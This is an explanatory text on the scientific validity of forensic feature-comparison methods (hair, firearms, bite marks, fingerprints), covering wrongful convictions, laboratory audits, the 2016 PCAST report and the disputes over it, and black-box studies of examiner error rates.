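Cole and colleagues counted at least 129 people nationwide who were wrongly convicted wholly or partly on hair comparison. In the 125 cases they analysed, 15 defendants had been sentenced to death, and the average time in prison was 15 years and four months. FBI examiners had testified in only 19 of the 125.

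Most defendants in the trials that the FBI flagged have not been exonerated. Many may be guilty, since an overstated match can still be correct. The FBI also urged the states to review the work of examiners it had trained. Cole and colleagues knew of no more than 17 states that had begun to do so by 2023, and none had published results.

### The Detroit firearms unit

In 2008 Detroit's police chief asked the state police to inspect the city's firearms unit. According to the Michigan State Police's *Detroit Police Department Firearms Unit Preliminary Audit Findings* (2008), auditors selected 30 completed cases from each of the unit's nine examiners, where possible, and added 33 finished prosecutions at the county prosecutor's request. Outside examiners then repeated the comparisons. In the first 200 or so cases they found 19 with serious errors, a category that included both false and missed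 identifications. *Put scientists, not cops, in crime labs* (Moran and Gross, 2008) reports that the final audit covered 283 cases and found an error rate above 10 percent.

Many of the causes were basic. When there were many cartridge cases, examiners often compared a few and assumed that the rest came from the same gun. Moran and Gross write that in several cases examiners apparently assumed that the ammunition came from the defendant's gun. The senior examiner, who had trained all the others, had made many false identifications. The unit also took its outside proficiency tests as a group and sent in a consensus answer, so its managers could not tell whether any one examiner was competent.

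The unit handled about 1,800 cases a year, so a 10 percent error rate would mean about 180 flawed cases each year. But it is unclear how well the audited cases represented the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Detroit crime lab shut down* called them random, while the preliminary audit says only that they were "selected". The audit also took 30 cases from each examiner, so examiners with small caseloads counted as much as those with large ones.

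The 10 percent figure counts cases instead of comparisons and mixes false identifications with missed ones, so it is neither a false positive rate nor a measure of sensitivity. The auditors also did not know the correct answers, so they counted an error when a second examiner, using the same kind of visual comparison, disagreed with the first.

Examiners sometimes make the same mistake, and an audit of this kind would miss it. *Report of Findings RISCL*, a review of Rhode Island's state crime laboratory, describes how all three examiners agreed on a false identification of cartridge cases. They gave too much weight to one mark and neglected others that should have led to an exclusion. The laboratory had also assigned the re-examination to the person who had verified the original result.

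Detroit closed its crime laboratory in 2008, which left about 31,000 firearm-related prosecutions to review. The county prosecutor called the task "admittedly impossible" and did not get funding for it until July 2010. By June 2011 her staff had closed 270 cases, according to Prison Legal News' *31,000 Criminal Cases Under Review After Detroit Crime Lab Closes*.

### Ray Krone's teeth

In December 1991 someone stabbed a bartender to death in the Phoenix lounge where she worked and left bite marks on her breast and neck. Police suspected Ray Krone, a customer with crooked front teeth, and had him bite into Styrofoam. At his trial in 1992 a forensic dentist told the jury that Krone's teeth matched the wounds and showed a video of casts of the teeth laid over the marks. The jury convicted Krone, and the judge sentenced him to death.

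Arizona's supreme court reversed Krone's conviction in 1995 because prosecutors had given the defence the video too late to prepare a response. It said that without the bite marks there would probably have been no case to put to a jury. But the court did not object to bite-mark comparison itself, and at a second trial in 1996 another jury heard the evidence and convicted Krone again. This time the judge had doubts about his guilt and imposed a life sentence.

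In 2002 a laboratory tested saliva and blood from the victim's clothing. The DNA matched Kenneth Phillips, not Krone. Phillips had lived near the lounge and was already in prison for a sex crime. Krone went free after more than ten years in prison.

### Anthony Ray Hinton and the six bullets

The error in Anthony Ray Hinton's case was harder to expose. In 1985 a robber shot three restaurant managers in separate attacks in the Birmingham, Alabama, area, killing two. The survivor picked Hinton out of a set of photographs, although defence witnesses said Hinton had been at work at the time. Police found a .38-calibre revolver in the house he shared with his mother, and state examiners concluded that it had fired all six bullets from the three crimes. According to the Alabama courts, nothing else tied Hinton to the two murders.

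Hinton's lawyer mistakenly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for a defence expert. He hired the only one he could find for that sum, though he considered the man's expertise inadequate. The expert testified that corrosion had destroyed the marks in the barrel, so nobody could say whether it had fired a particular bullet. On cross-examination he admitted that he had only one eye and had struggled to use the state laboratory's microscope. The jury convicted Hinton, and he was sentenced to death.

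Hinton's new lawyers brought in three experienced firearms examiners, one of whom had run the FBI's firearms unit. None could match any of the six bullets to the revolver. One asked a state examiner to show him the marks behind the original identification, as AFTE's ethics code encourages, but the state examiner refused. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the trial lawyer's mistake about funding had made his work constitutionally deficient. The Court did not rule on whether firearm comparison was reliable. When the state's own experts also failed to link the bullets to the gun, prosecutors dropped the charges, and Hinton left prison in April 2015 after almost 30 years.

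DNA identified another man in Krone's case, but nothing comparable happened in Hinton's. The state's witnesses had claimed to identify the gun that fired the bullets. The later examiners' result was in effect inconclusive and did not show that a different gun had fired them. Hinton was freed because several experts disagreed with the state's witnesses, and most prisoners can't pay for even one expert.

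### Counting exonerations

The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* recorded 147 exonerations in the United States that year and found false or misleading forensic evidence in 42 of them, or 29 percent. Its *2025 Report* gives 39 such cases for 2025, or 40 percent of that year's exonerations, and updates the 2024 figures to 44 of 158. The number of such cases fell by five, but their share rose because total exonerations fell by a larger proportion.

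These counts cover much more than feature comparison. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) ranks false forensic evidence as the third most common cause of wrongful death sentences, but the 2025 example it stresses is shaken baby syndrome, a medical diagnosis. For bite marks, The Intercept (2015) reported at least 24 wrongful convictions. In April 2025, a Louisiana judge threw out the murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who was sent to death row in 1998 partly on bite-mark evidence. The state appealed.

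In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld looked for the trial transcripts of 156 people whom DNA had later cleared and whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution. They found 137 and judged that analysts had given invalid testimony in 60 percent of them. The study had no comparison group of guilty defendants, so it does not show how much the testimony contributed to the wrongful convictions. The FBI review found a higher rate of overstatement among defendants who, for the most part, have not been exonerated.

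None of these counts can be turned into an error rate. Exonerated defendants were wrongly convicted, so forensic mistakes should be more common in their cases than in ordinary ones. But many mistakes never come to light, because the evidence is lost, the prisoner has no lawyer, or the defendant pleaded guilty and nobody looked again. Firearm errors are especially likely to stay hidden, since a gunman can kill from a distance without leaving DNA. A small number of firearms exonerations is therefore weak evidence that firearm examiners rarely make mistakes.

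## What the PCAST report required and who disagreed

Exonerations and laboratory audits showed that examiners make mistakes, but not how often. Congress asked the National Research Council to examine the whole field, and the council published its findings in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. According to PCAST's later summary, the council found that training requirements varied widely between laboratories, many comparison methods had no good system for determining error rates, and researchers had not studied how rare the features used by examiners were. It did not blame the failures on a few rogue analysts or badly run laboratories. The council wrote that bite-mark and firearm identifications, among others, reached juries "without any meaningful scientific validation".

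The council made 13 main recommendations and called for a new federal agency to oversee forensic science and for tests of how accurate forensic methods were. The Obama administration responded with an advisory commission in 2013. In 2014 NIST set up the standards committees known as OSAC, whose roughly 600 volunteers came largely from the forensic profession. Research money remained scarce. PCAST estimated that the three main federal funders together spent about $13.5 million a year on outside research into the foundations of forensic science.

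In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST whether scientists could do more. PCAST found that nobody had clearly set out what a forensic method must achieve to count as scientifically valid, or judged specific methods against such a standard. It collected more than 2,000 papers, consulted judges, statisticians and FBI scientists, and published its report in September 2016.

### The case for testing

PCAST explained that jurors can't interpret a resemblance between two samples unless they know how often samples from different sources would share it. Jurors can sometimes judge this for themselves. If police found half of a torn ransom note at a crime scene and the other half in the defendant's home, anyone could see that two unrelated scraps would be unlikely to fit. PCAST contrasted such cases with an expert's testimony that two DNA samples both contain a section of a certain gene exactly 174 units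 long. Jurors might think this was a remarkable coincidence unless they were told that more than 99.9 percent of people have a section of that length.

For DNA from one person, scientists can calculate how often false matches should occur and check each step of the method separately. They can't check an examiner's judgment step by step, so PCAST required black-box studies, which test the whole process. The samples had to resemble those in real cases, and several groups had to run the studies in case the first result was a fluke.

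Until a method has been tested, PCAST wrote, an examiner's statement that two samples match is "scientifically meaningless" and has no value as evidence. That goes slightly too far, because a match by an untested method may be informative, as Kaye argued about hair. But nobody can say how informative it is, so jurors have to guess, and they tend to guess too high. In one online experiment, mock jurors estimated that a qualified examiner would wrongly match samples from two different people about once in 5.5 million fingerprint comparisons, and once in a million comparisons of hair or bite marks.

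PCAST accepted that experience qualifies experts for some tasks. A surgeon may be able to say from experience whether a colleague acted properly in the operating room. But someone has to measure how often two guns leave similar marks, and examiners seldom learn from casework whether their conclusions were right. According to a leading textbook on footwear, examiners can identify a shoe from a single mark if an experienced examiner believes the mark would not occur on another shoe. PCAST remarked that a positive identification then depends on the examiner "being positive about the identification".

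Certification, codes of ethics and agreement among colleagues can't replace the measurement either, since pseudoscientific fields have them too. Research showing that no two objects are alike can't replace it either. One researcher studied 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe, all worn by one man over eight years. The runner stepped carefully on paper with shoe polish on the soles, and the researcher found small differences between the prints of different pairs. The study shows that worn shoes differ, but not that an examiner could tell them apart from a partial print in mud.

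### What a good test requires

PCAST set out conditions for these studies, and added some in its criticism of earlier firearms research:

- Each comparison should be independent of the others. If an examiner sorting a pile of cartridge cases decides that A and B came from the same gun, then C must match both or neither, so one answer helps with the next. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a military laboratory, compared such tests to a Sudoku puzzle.
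- The test should be open-set, meaning that the true source is sometimes missing. If it is always there, examiners can get every answer right by picking the closest candidate. In a real case, the closest candidate may be an innocent person's gun.
- The samples should be numerous and resemble those in casework. Success with complete, clearly scanned fingerprints says little about smudged partial ones.
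- Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with during the test should know the answers, because even an unintended hint could improve the results.
- Researchers should fix the design and the analysis in advance. If they can change the rules after seeing the results, they can make errors disappear by redefining them. Regulators ask the same of drug trials.
- The people who run the study should have no stake in how it turns out. A drug company may pay for a trial, but independent doctors conduct it.
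- Other scientists should be able to check the data, and separate groups should reach similar results. A single study may reflect the peculiarities of one set of guns or one group of volunteers.

The commercial proficiency tests that many examiners already took did not meet these conditions. Examiners typically received only one or two problems a year, and the leading provider marked answers against the participants' consensus. Its president had said publicly that the forensic community preferred easy tests.

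### A valid method and a valid result

PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity that courts had often treated as one. Foundational validity concerns the method itself and requires studies showing that examiners who use it get repeatable, reproducible and accurate results, at levels that have been measured and are good enough for the purpose. Validity as applied concerns the use of the method in a particular case. PCAST meant the two to correspond to Rule 702's separate requirements that testimony come from reliable methods and that the expert apply them reliably.

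Suppose several good studies found that firearms examiners falsely identify 1 percent of different-source pairs, excluding inconclusive results. If that were accurate enough for court, the method would be foundationally valid. But before relying on a match, the court would also need to know that the examiner had done well on realistic tests, followed the procedure and kept notes that others could check. If the cartridge case was badly corroded, the studies would have to include corroded ones. The examiner would also have to tell the jury the error rate and could not imply greater accuracy. The Detroit examiners who compared a few cartridge cases and assumed that the rest came from the same gun would not have met these requirements, even if the method were sound. And even a very careful dentist cannot make up for the lack of evidence that bite-mark comparison works.

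PCAST reached these verdicts in 2016:

| Method | Foundational validity |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Established |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not established when analysts interpret the mixture by judgment. Established for some software, but only for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA |
| Bite marks | Far from established, with little prospect of improvement |
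| Fingerprints | Established, but with a higher false positive rate than many jurors would expect |
| Firearms | Not established, because only one study had a suitable design |
| Footwear | Not established for linking a print to one particular shoe |
| Hair | Not established by the studies that the Department of Justice had cited |

PCAST judged firearms analysis much less harshly than bite marks. It said that a second well-designed study had to confirm the first, not that firearms examiners were usually wrong, and it left the courts to decide whether juries should hear them. It did not question whether footwear examiners could tell a shoe's size or make from a print, which is a much easier task. For hair, it reviewed only the Department of Justice's supporting document, and extended its conclusion to the wider literature the following year.

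### Objections from prosecutors and the FBI

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which speaks for some 2,500 chief prosecutors, wrote to Obama that November. It argued mainly that feature comparison is "technical" or "specialized" knowledge, which Rule 702 covers along with scientific knowledge, so courts may admit it without proof of scientific validity. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the Supreme Court tied the reliability of scientific evidence to scientific validity. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), which concerned other kinds of expertise, the Court told judges to look for a reliable basis in the knowledge and experience of the expert's field. The association accused PCAST of calling the methods a branch of measurement science merely to bring them under Daubert.

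The Department of Justice later undercut part of this argument while defending the same methods. In its 2021 statement on the PCAST report, it pointed out that the Supreme Court had told judges not to distinguish between scientific and technical knowledge when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. All expert testimony must be relevant and reliable, although a judge may accept experience as a basis for reliability. The prosecutors were therefore partly right about the law, since a judge can admit testimony from an examiner whose method has never met PCAST's standard, but calling a method technical does not show how often examiners are wrong.

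The association also questioned the panel's independence. Eric Lander, who co-chaired PCAST and led the working group, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, and the group included no forensic scientists. The complaint was fair because PCAST itself wanted people with no stake in the results to run the tests. The panel's makeup gave readers good reason to check its work for omissions.

The FBI (2016) published a response on the day the report came out. It accepted the need for empirical evidence but suggested that PCAST had overlooked relevant studies, and the Department of Justice said that the omission of numerous suitable studies discredited the report. PCAST asked for the missing research and described the replies in an addendum (PCAST, 2017). Twenty-six organizations and individuals cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. None of them identified a suitable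 study that PCAST had missed on bite marks, footwear, hair or firearms. A leading footwear researcher confirmed that nobody had yet published one in her field. In late December 2016 the Department of Justice said that it had no further studies to offer.

The prosecutors' association cited more than 40 published firearms studies, involving close to a thousand examiners, that it said PCAST had dismissed. That dispute was about the quality of the studies. The association called PCAST's conditions arbitrary, but it did not explain how a test that always includes the right gun could show what examiners do when that gun is missing.

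A stronger complaint was that PCAST had not applied its own conditions to fingerprints. It based its favourable verdict largely on two studies by crime laboratories, one of them the FBI Laboratory, although it wanted organizations with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee such research. PCAST was inconsistent, but if laboratories with a stake in the outcome are likely to make their own methods look good, that is a reason to be more cautious about fingerprints and doesn't support the methods that failed.

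The association also defended bite-mark evidence. It argued that in child abuse cases, only a few people may have had access to the child, and a dentist can often exclude all but one of them. A short list of suspects makes the dentist's task easier, but it helps only if dentists can exclude people reliably. PCAST found that they could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

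### Whether anything can replace testing

Many forensic organizations told PCAST that tests were valuable but that a method's validity could be established without them, though none proposed another way to do so. OSAC's fingerprint committee compared forensic examiners to doctors, who often rely on experience to treat patients when there is no good research. PCAST replied that doctors act for the patient's benefit and with the patient's consent, whereas a defendant has not agreed to take part in an experiment. It added that no law requires doctors' decisions to rest on reliable methods.

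PCAST applied the same rule to computer programs. In a New York murder case in 2016, two competing programs gave conflicting results on whether the defendant had contributed about 1 percent of a DNA mixture. The judge excluded the evidence because nobody had tested the software enough. Mark Perlin, who developed one program, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because the program's mathematics made it impossible to implicate someone wrongly. John Buckleton, who developed the other, agreed with PCAST that it was needed. The underlying formula may be sound, but the programs also make assumptions about how DNA behaves in damaged or mixed samples, and only tests can show whether those assumptions hold.

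The fingerprint committee also worried that black-box studies would use up scarce research money. These studies show how often examiners are wrong but not why, and they do little to help turn a subjective method into an objective one. PCAST largely agreed for methods that already had good tests, such as fingerprint analysis. For untested methods, it said examiners could either test the subjective method or stop testifying based on it while researchers developed an objective replacement.

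### The Justice Department's 2021 statement

The Department of Justice announced after the report's release that it would not follow the recommendations. In January 2021 it published a detailed rebuttal, noting that judges had begun to cite PCAST when limiting firearms testimony.

The Department of Justice first argued that examiners take no important measurements. They compare patterns by eye and report their conclusions in words, so in its view the standards of metrology, the science of measurement, do not apply to them. PCAST had placed feature comparison within metrology and cited the field's international vocabulary as its authority. But in that vocabulary, "measurement" applies only to properties with a size that a number can express, such as length. Other properties, such as a person's sex or the colour of a paint sample, are classed as "nominal".

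This is largely correct as a description of current practice. The Innocence Project (2021), which campaigns against much of this evidence and so has an interest in the dispute, replied that examiners ought to rely on objective measurements. This does not show that they already do. But the case for testing does not depend on whether comparison counts as measurement. The vocabulary gives the colour of a chemical spot test as an example of a nominal property, and a chemist can still count how often the test turns the wrong colour. PCAST gave the example of a pregnancy test, which gives only a yes or no result, but which scientists do not consider valid until someone has measured how often it is wrong.

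The Department of Justice had a better argument against treating the conditions for a good study as a checklist. It conceded that none of them was "novel or controversial" on its own, but disputed that a study had to meet all of them to count. By the department's count, PCAST had accepted only three of more than 2,000 papers. The medical guidance that PCAST cited in support is not binding, and US rules for medical devices accept several kinds of evidence, including partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories. The international standard for testing laboratories requires only as much validation as the intended use demands. The department also cited a 2017 review of fingerprint research by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which weighed the literature as a whole because studies with different weaknesses can support one another.

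The Innocence Project answered that researchers may choose among designs, but the design must suit the purpose. The medical rules that the department quoted also exclude "random experience" as evidence that a device works. Studies can make up for one another's weaknesses only if those weaknesses differ. Ten closed-set tests all share the same weakness, because each lets examiners succeed by choosing the closest candidate.

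The Department of Justice defended closed-set tests because many involved guns made one after another, whose marks are unusually hard to tell apart, and because real evidence also tends to arrive in groups. Using similar guns does make the tests harder. But as the Innocence Project pointed out, the tests resemble casework only when the true source is among the candidates, and nobody knows whether it is when the suspect may be innocent.

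Still, the objection to a rigid checklist is partly right, because an imperfect study can add to the evidence if its flaws do not hide the errors that matter. PCAST had already moved some way towards this view in 2017, when it said that judges had to decide whether one well-designed firearms study, together with weaker ones, was legally sufficient.

### One error rate for every examiner

The Department of Justice also argued that no single error rate fits all laboratories, examiners and cases. Some comparisons are harder than others, and some examiners are more skilled or more cautious. In the one firearms study PCAST accepted, five of 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Study participants also know they are being tested and work without a laboratory's usual checks. When researchers in one fingerprint study sent false identifications to other examiners for verification,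 none of those who responded confirmed the identifications.

This objection is largely right. Suppose that 95 of 100 examiners falsely identify 0.5 percent of different-source pairs, that the other five falsely identify 20 percent, and that nobody gives inconclusive answers. The average is about 1.5 percent, three times the rate for most of the examiners and far below the rate for the other five. A juror who hears only the average learns little about the examiner who is testifying.

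But that is a reason to test individual examiners as well, which PCAST also wanted. If nobody has measured the witness's own error rate, the average is the best figure available, and leaving it out would let jurors keep assuming that errors are one in a million. Routine proficiency tests include too few problems to measure an individual's rate. An examiner who was tested on two different-source pairs a year for 20 years and never made a false identification could still have a false positive rate as high as 7 percent.

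Verification by a second examiner may well make casework more accurate than the studies suggest. How much it helps depends on whether the second examiner knows the first one's answer. In Rhode Island, three examiners agreed on the same false identification. Researchers could settle the question by testing the whole laboratory procedure, including verification, on samples with known answers.

The Department of Justice argued that no general error rate exists, but departed from that principle by combining about 20 firearms studies and reporting false positive rates from zero to just over 1 percent, well under the 5 percent ceiling PCAST had suggested. Some of these figures are not false positive rates. For one study from Miami-Dade, the department listed 0.40 percent, which is the share of all identifications that were wrong (11 out of 2,745). PCAST had calculated a false positive rate of 2.1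 percent from only the samples whose true source was missing from the test, excluding inconclusive results. The department's figure is lower mainly because its denominator consists almost entirely of correct matches, which do not show how examiners treat an innocent person's gun.

The Department of Justice also argued that the best protection for someone wrongly accused is the chance to have the evidence tested again. It took this argument from a 1996 National Research Council report on DNA. A second DNA test can expose a mix-up or contamination, but the Innocence Project replied that repeating an unreliable method does not make it reliable. Steven Chaney had his own expert examine the bite-mark evidence against him and was wrongly convicted anyway. Keith Harward, another innocent man, could not find a bite-mark expert who would contradict the prosecution's.

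In February 2021, after a change of administration, the Innocence Project asked the department's acting leaders to retract the statement. The department's 2023 rules for firearms examiners matched the statement's position, at least on measurement.

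## Controlled tests of fingerprint and bite-mark examiners

Both methods depend on an examiner's judgment, but PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison and rejected bite-mark comparison because fingerprint examiners had done well in tests with known answers, while forensic dentists had done badly.

A fingerprint examiner usually starts with a latent print, the partial and often smudged mark that a finger leaves on an object. The examiner looks for features such as points where a ridge ends or forks, and checks whether a known print has them in the same arrangement. Examiners have no common threshold for a match. According to PCAST, some require eight or twelve shared features, others use no fixed number, and some exclude a known print over a single difference that distortion cannot explain.

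### The FBI study

The FBI Laboratory and the research organization Noblis ran the first large test, which Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. They recruited 169 practising examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. They gave each examiner about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, with 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database covering 58 million people for known prints that resembled the latent ones.

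The test software first showed the latent print alone. It showed the known print only after the examiner had decided whether the latent print was clear enough to use. Examiners could not return to earlier pairs.

Examiners made 4,083 comparisons between prints from different sources, using latent prints they had judged clear enough for an identification. They made six false identifications, a false positive rate of 0.15 percent when inconclusive answers are included in the denominator. PCAST excluded the 455 inconclusive answers, which raised the rate to 6 in 3,628, or 1 in 604.

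PCAST's upper confidence bound is the error rate at which examiners would make six or fewer mistakes only 5 percent of the time. At that rate they would average 11.84 mistakes in 3,628 comparisons, or about 1 in 306, so the true rate could reasonably be that high. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because many examiners judged the same 224 pairs and their answers were not fully independent.

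Five examiners made the six mistakes, and no two made the same mistake. On one pair, 24 of 30 examiners correctly excluded the known print and only one wrongly identified it as a match. Four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanized metal, and the chemical and powder treatment had often left their ridges light instead of dark. The researchers concluded that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six mistakes.

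Examiners wrongly excluded the true source far more often than they made false identifications. They did so in 7.5 percent of same-source comparisons, with inconclusive answers included in the denominator, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. PCAST gave the study's sensitivity as 92.5 percent, but that figure is 100 minus 7.5, so it counts inconclusive answers as identifications and overstates the actual sensitivity.

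About seven months later, some of the examiners judged a subset of the pairs again without being told they had seen them before. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) reported in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that the examiners repeated none of the four false identifications they had made on these pairs, but repeated 30 percent of their wrong exclusions. Most changes of mind concerned whether a print held enough information for a decision.

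### The Miami-Dade study

The second study that PCAST accepted seemed to show a much higher error rate. In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (2014), Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, who worked for the county's police department, tested 109 examiners with 80 latent prints. Examiners compared each latent print with the finger and palm prints of three people. The true source was among the three for 56 of the latent prints and missing for the other 24.

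| Answer | True source present | True source absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 2,457 | Not possible |
| Wrong identification | 39 | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 446 | 403 |
| Exclusion of all three people | 235 (wrong) | 953 (correct) |

From these results, PCAST calculated a false positive rate of 42 in 995, or 1 in 24, excluding inconclusive answers, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. That is about 25 times the rate in the FBI study. The difference is odd because the Miami-Dade researchers did not choose non-matching prints for their resemblance to the latent prints, which should have made the test easier.

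Much of the reported false positive rate comes from how the researchers calculated it. Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018), in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination*, pointed out that the numerator and denominator cover different situations. Examiners made 39 of the 42 errors in the numerator when the true source was present. But the denominator of 995 decisions includes only the 42 errors and the 953 correct exclusions, leaving out thousands of other decisions that examiners made with the true source present.

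In the cases where the true source was absent, examiners made 3 errors in 956 conclusive decisions, or about 1 in 319, with an upper bound of roughly 1 in 123. This rate is compatible with the FBI result. It is also more relevant to an innocent suspect, whose fingers could not have left the print.

OSAC's fingerprint committee proposed dividing the 42 errors by all 3,687 conclusive decisions, which gives 1.1 percent. This at least treats both situations alike, but two-thirds of the denominator consists of correct identifications. The Department of Justice's low figure for the Miami-Dade firearms study has the same flaw.

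### The dispute over clerical errors

Pacheco and colleagues thought that 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical. Typically, the examiner had chosen the correct person but written down the wrong finger, such as the left index finger instead of the right. Examiners in the FBI study could not make this mistake, because the software showed them only one known print at a time.

PCAST refused to drop these 35 errors after the fact. It calculated that without them the rate would be 7 in 960, or 1 in 137, with an upper bound of 1 in 73, again excluding inconclusive answers. Ausdemore and colleagues would keep the errors but count them separately from identifications of the wrong person.

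Counting clerical errors separately seems right when an examiner names the wrong finger of the right person, because that mistake does not implicate anyone else. But Pacheco and colleagues' definition of a clerical error also covered choosing the wrong person's prints while naming the correct finger, which in a real case could send an innocent person to prison. Some examiners may have truly confused two similar fingers of one person. If so, they might have confused similar fingers from two different people.

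### Close non-matches from database searches

Police often search a latent print against a database because they have no suspect. The software returns the most similar known prints, and an examiner decides whether any match. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that larger databases are more likely to contain a close non-match, a print from another person that is hard to distinguish from the latent one.

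Suppose that one unrelated finger in 100 million would resemble a particular latent print closely enough that an examiner might mistake it for the source. An examiner who compares the print with one suspect's ten fingers will almost certainly not see such a finger. A search of the FBI database that Ulery and colleagues used, which held prints from 580 million fingers, would return about six.

A 2011 Australian study tested 37 fingerprint experts and did not allow inconclusive answers. The experts made three false identifications in 444 comparisons with lookalikes from a national database, and none in 444 comparisons with randomly chosen prints. Three errors are too few to measure the added risk from lookalikes precisely. The experts did much better than 37 novices, which is good evidence of real skill. But in a 2012 experiment, experts made 17 false identifications in the 711 comparisons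 of prints from different sources where they reached a conclusion, or 2.4 percent. Results have therefore varied with the prints, the examiners and the design of the test.

The FBI has since replaced its database with a system called Next Generation Identification. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a new black-box study based on known prints returned by searches of this system. The study gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each to judge, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026). The researchers released the examiners' responses, so other statisticians can check how much the error rates depend on how inconclusive answers are treated.

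The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a large study of palm-print comparisons, in which 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions. The false positive rate was 0.7 percent, and examiners wrongly excluded 9.5 percent of true sources. As with fingerprints, examiners were much more likely to miss a true match than to report a false one. It is unclear from the review's summary whether these rates include inconclusive answers.

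### The three premises of bite-mark comparison

Linking a bite to a person requires that people's front teeth differ enough to tell them apart, that skin records the differences, and that examiners can read the record. Sauerwein and colleagues considered more than 400 sources for a NIST review completed in 2023 and did not find sufficient support for any of these conditions.

The best-known evidence that teeth are unique was a 1984 study of 397 bites in wax. The researchers measured 12 features of each bite and calculated that the chance of two bites sharing all of them was less than one in six trillion, but they assumed without evidence that the features were independent of one another. In 2010 other researchers compared 344 dental casts directly. The 1984 reasoning implied a chance of less than one in a million that any two casts in the collection would match on five teeth, but the researchers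 found 32 such matches. Sauerwein and colleagues wrote that too little research exists on how common particular arrangements of the front teeth are.

In comments on the draft that NIST (2022) published, OSAC's committee of forensic dentists objected that these studies show the limits of the measuring techniques, not that two people have identical teeth. This is a reasonable point about teeth, but it does little to support bite-mark evidence, because an examiner cannot use differences too fine for a bruise to record.

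The evidence on skin was no better. Researchers used known teeth to make bite marks on pigs and human cadavers and found that the skin distorted the pattern in every direction. In one experiment, marks from the same teeth had inconsistent measurements under every test condition. Sauerwein and colleagues also noted that several bites by one person on the same victim can look different. Real bites are probably harder to interpret than experimental ones because victims struggle.

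### Whether dentists can recognize and match a bite

A dentist has to decide whether teeth made a mark before comparing it with anyone's teeth. The American Board of Forensic Odontology tested this judgment by showing photographs of 100 injuries to dentists it had certified. It asked them whether there was enough evidence for an opinion; whether the injury was a human bite, looked like one, or was something else; and whether distinct arches and tooth marks were visible.

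Thirty-eight dentists finished the test. On the first question, they all agreed in only four of the 100 cases, and at least 90 percent agreed in 20. At least 90 percent agreed on all three questions in eight cases. The test measured agreement, not accuracy, but when two dentists disagree about whether an injury is a human bite, at least one of them must be wrong.

In a smaller Australian study, 15 forensic dentists examined photographs of six injuries. Living victims had confirmed that five of these were bites. The dentists' opinions varied widely on all six. Those with more than 20 years of experience tended to disagree the most about whether teeth had made a mark.

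PCAST found only a few studies of bite-mark examiners' accuracy, and several had serious flaws. In the earliest, from 1975, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pig skin to the teeth of 24 volunteers. They were wrong 28 percent of the time when the bite was fresh, 65 percent when it was an hour old and 84 percent when it was a day old. Random guessing would be wrong 96 percent of the time, so even the oldest marks held some information, but far too little for a criminal trial.

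A 2001 study gave 32 certified dentists four bite marks and seven sets of teeth, which always included the true biter's. The dentists called 11 percent of comparisons with the wrong teeth at least a "possible" match. Three of the marks came from criminal cases in which the researchers assumed that the convicted defendant was the biter, so the correct answers for those marks were not known for certain.

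Two other studies used bite marks that the researchers had created. In one, ten certified dentists each took ten tests with two candidate sets of teeth, and the average false positive rate was 15.9 percent. In the other, published in 2010, a biting machine marked live pigs with the teeth of three people, but the examiners received the teeth of only two of them, plus those of a fourth person whose teeth had not been used. When the teeth that made a bite were missing, certified dentists wrongly matched the bite to someone else 17 percent of the time. PCAST does not say in its summaries how either study counted inconclusive answers.

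All these studies are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. But examiners did poorly in studies with several different designs, including closed-set tests that should have been easier than casework. PCAST advised against spending much money on trying to make bite-mark analysis scientifically valid.

### The odontologists' reply

Three organizations of forensic dentists jointly answered the final NIST review in AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*. They accepted many of the review's details but argued that its conclusions went beyond the data. They also complained that none of NIST's authors was a forensic dentist.

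Most importantly, they conceded that their field had abandoned "assigning a bitemark to an individual" many years earlier. Such an assignment helped send Ray Krone to death row. They said that such mistakes dated from the 1980s and 1990s and that certified dentists now followed stricter standards, but they cited no test showing that dentists who follow those standards are more accurate.

They mainly defended the more modest claims that a dentist may still be able to recognize a bite, tell an adult's from a child's, or exclude a suspect, and that an exclusion can protect an innocent person. Teeth can be informative without being unique, as height and eye colour are. They also suggested that some parts of the body may distort a bite less than others, and criticized NIST for not looking into this.

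The existing evidence on bite-mark examiners is discouraging. In a 1999 study, 29 forensic dental experts and 80 other people, including students and laypeople, judged whether bites from 50 court cases came from adults or children. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every group scored between 0.62 and 0.69. The study used court verdicts as the correct answers, so the true scores could be somewhat different. Exclusions have the same problem as matches, since distorted skin can also make the real biter's teeth appear not to fit the mark.

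The organizations correctly pointed out that fingerprints and tool marks are also often partial and distorted. Distortion alone therefore does not disqualify a method. Fingerprint examiners have shown in tests that they can usually make accurate comparisons despite distortion, but forensic dentists have not.

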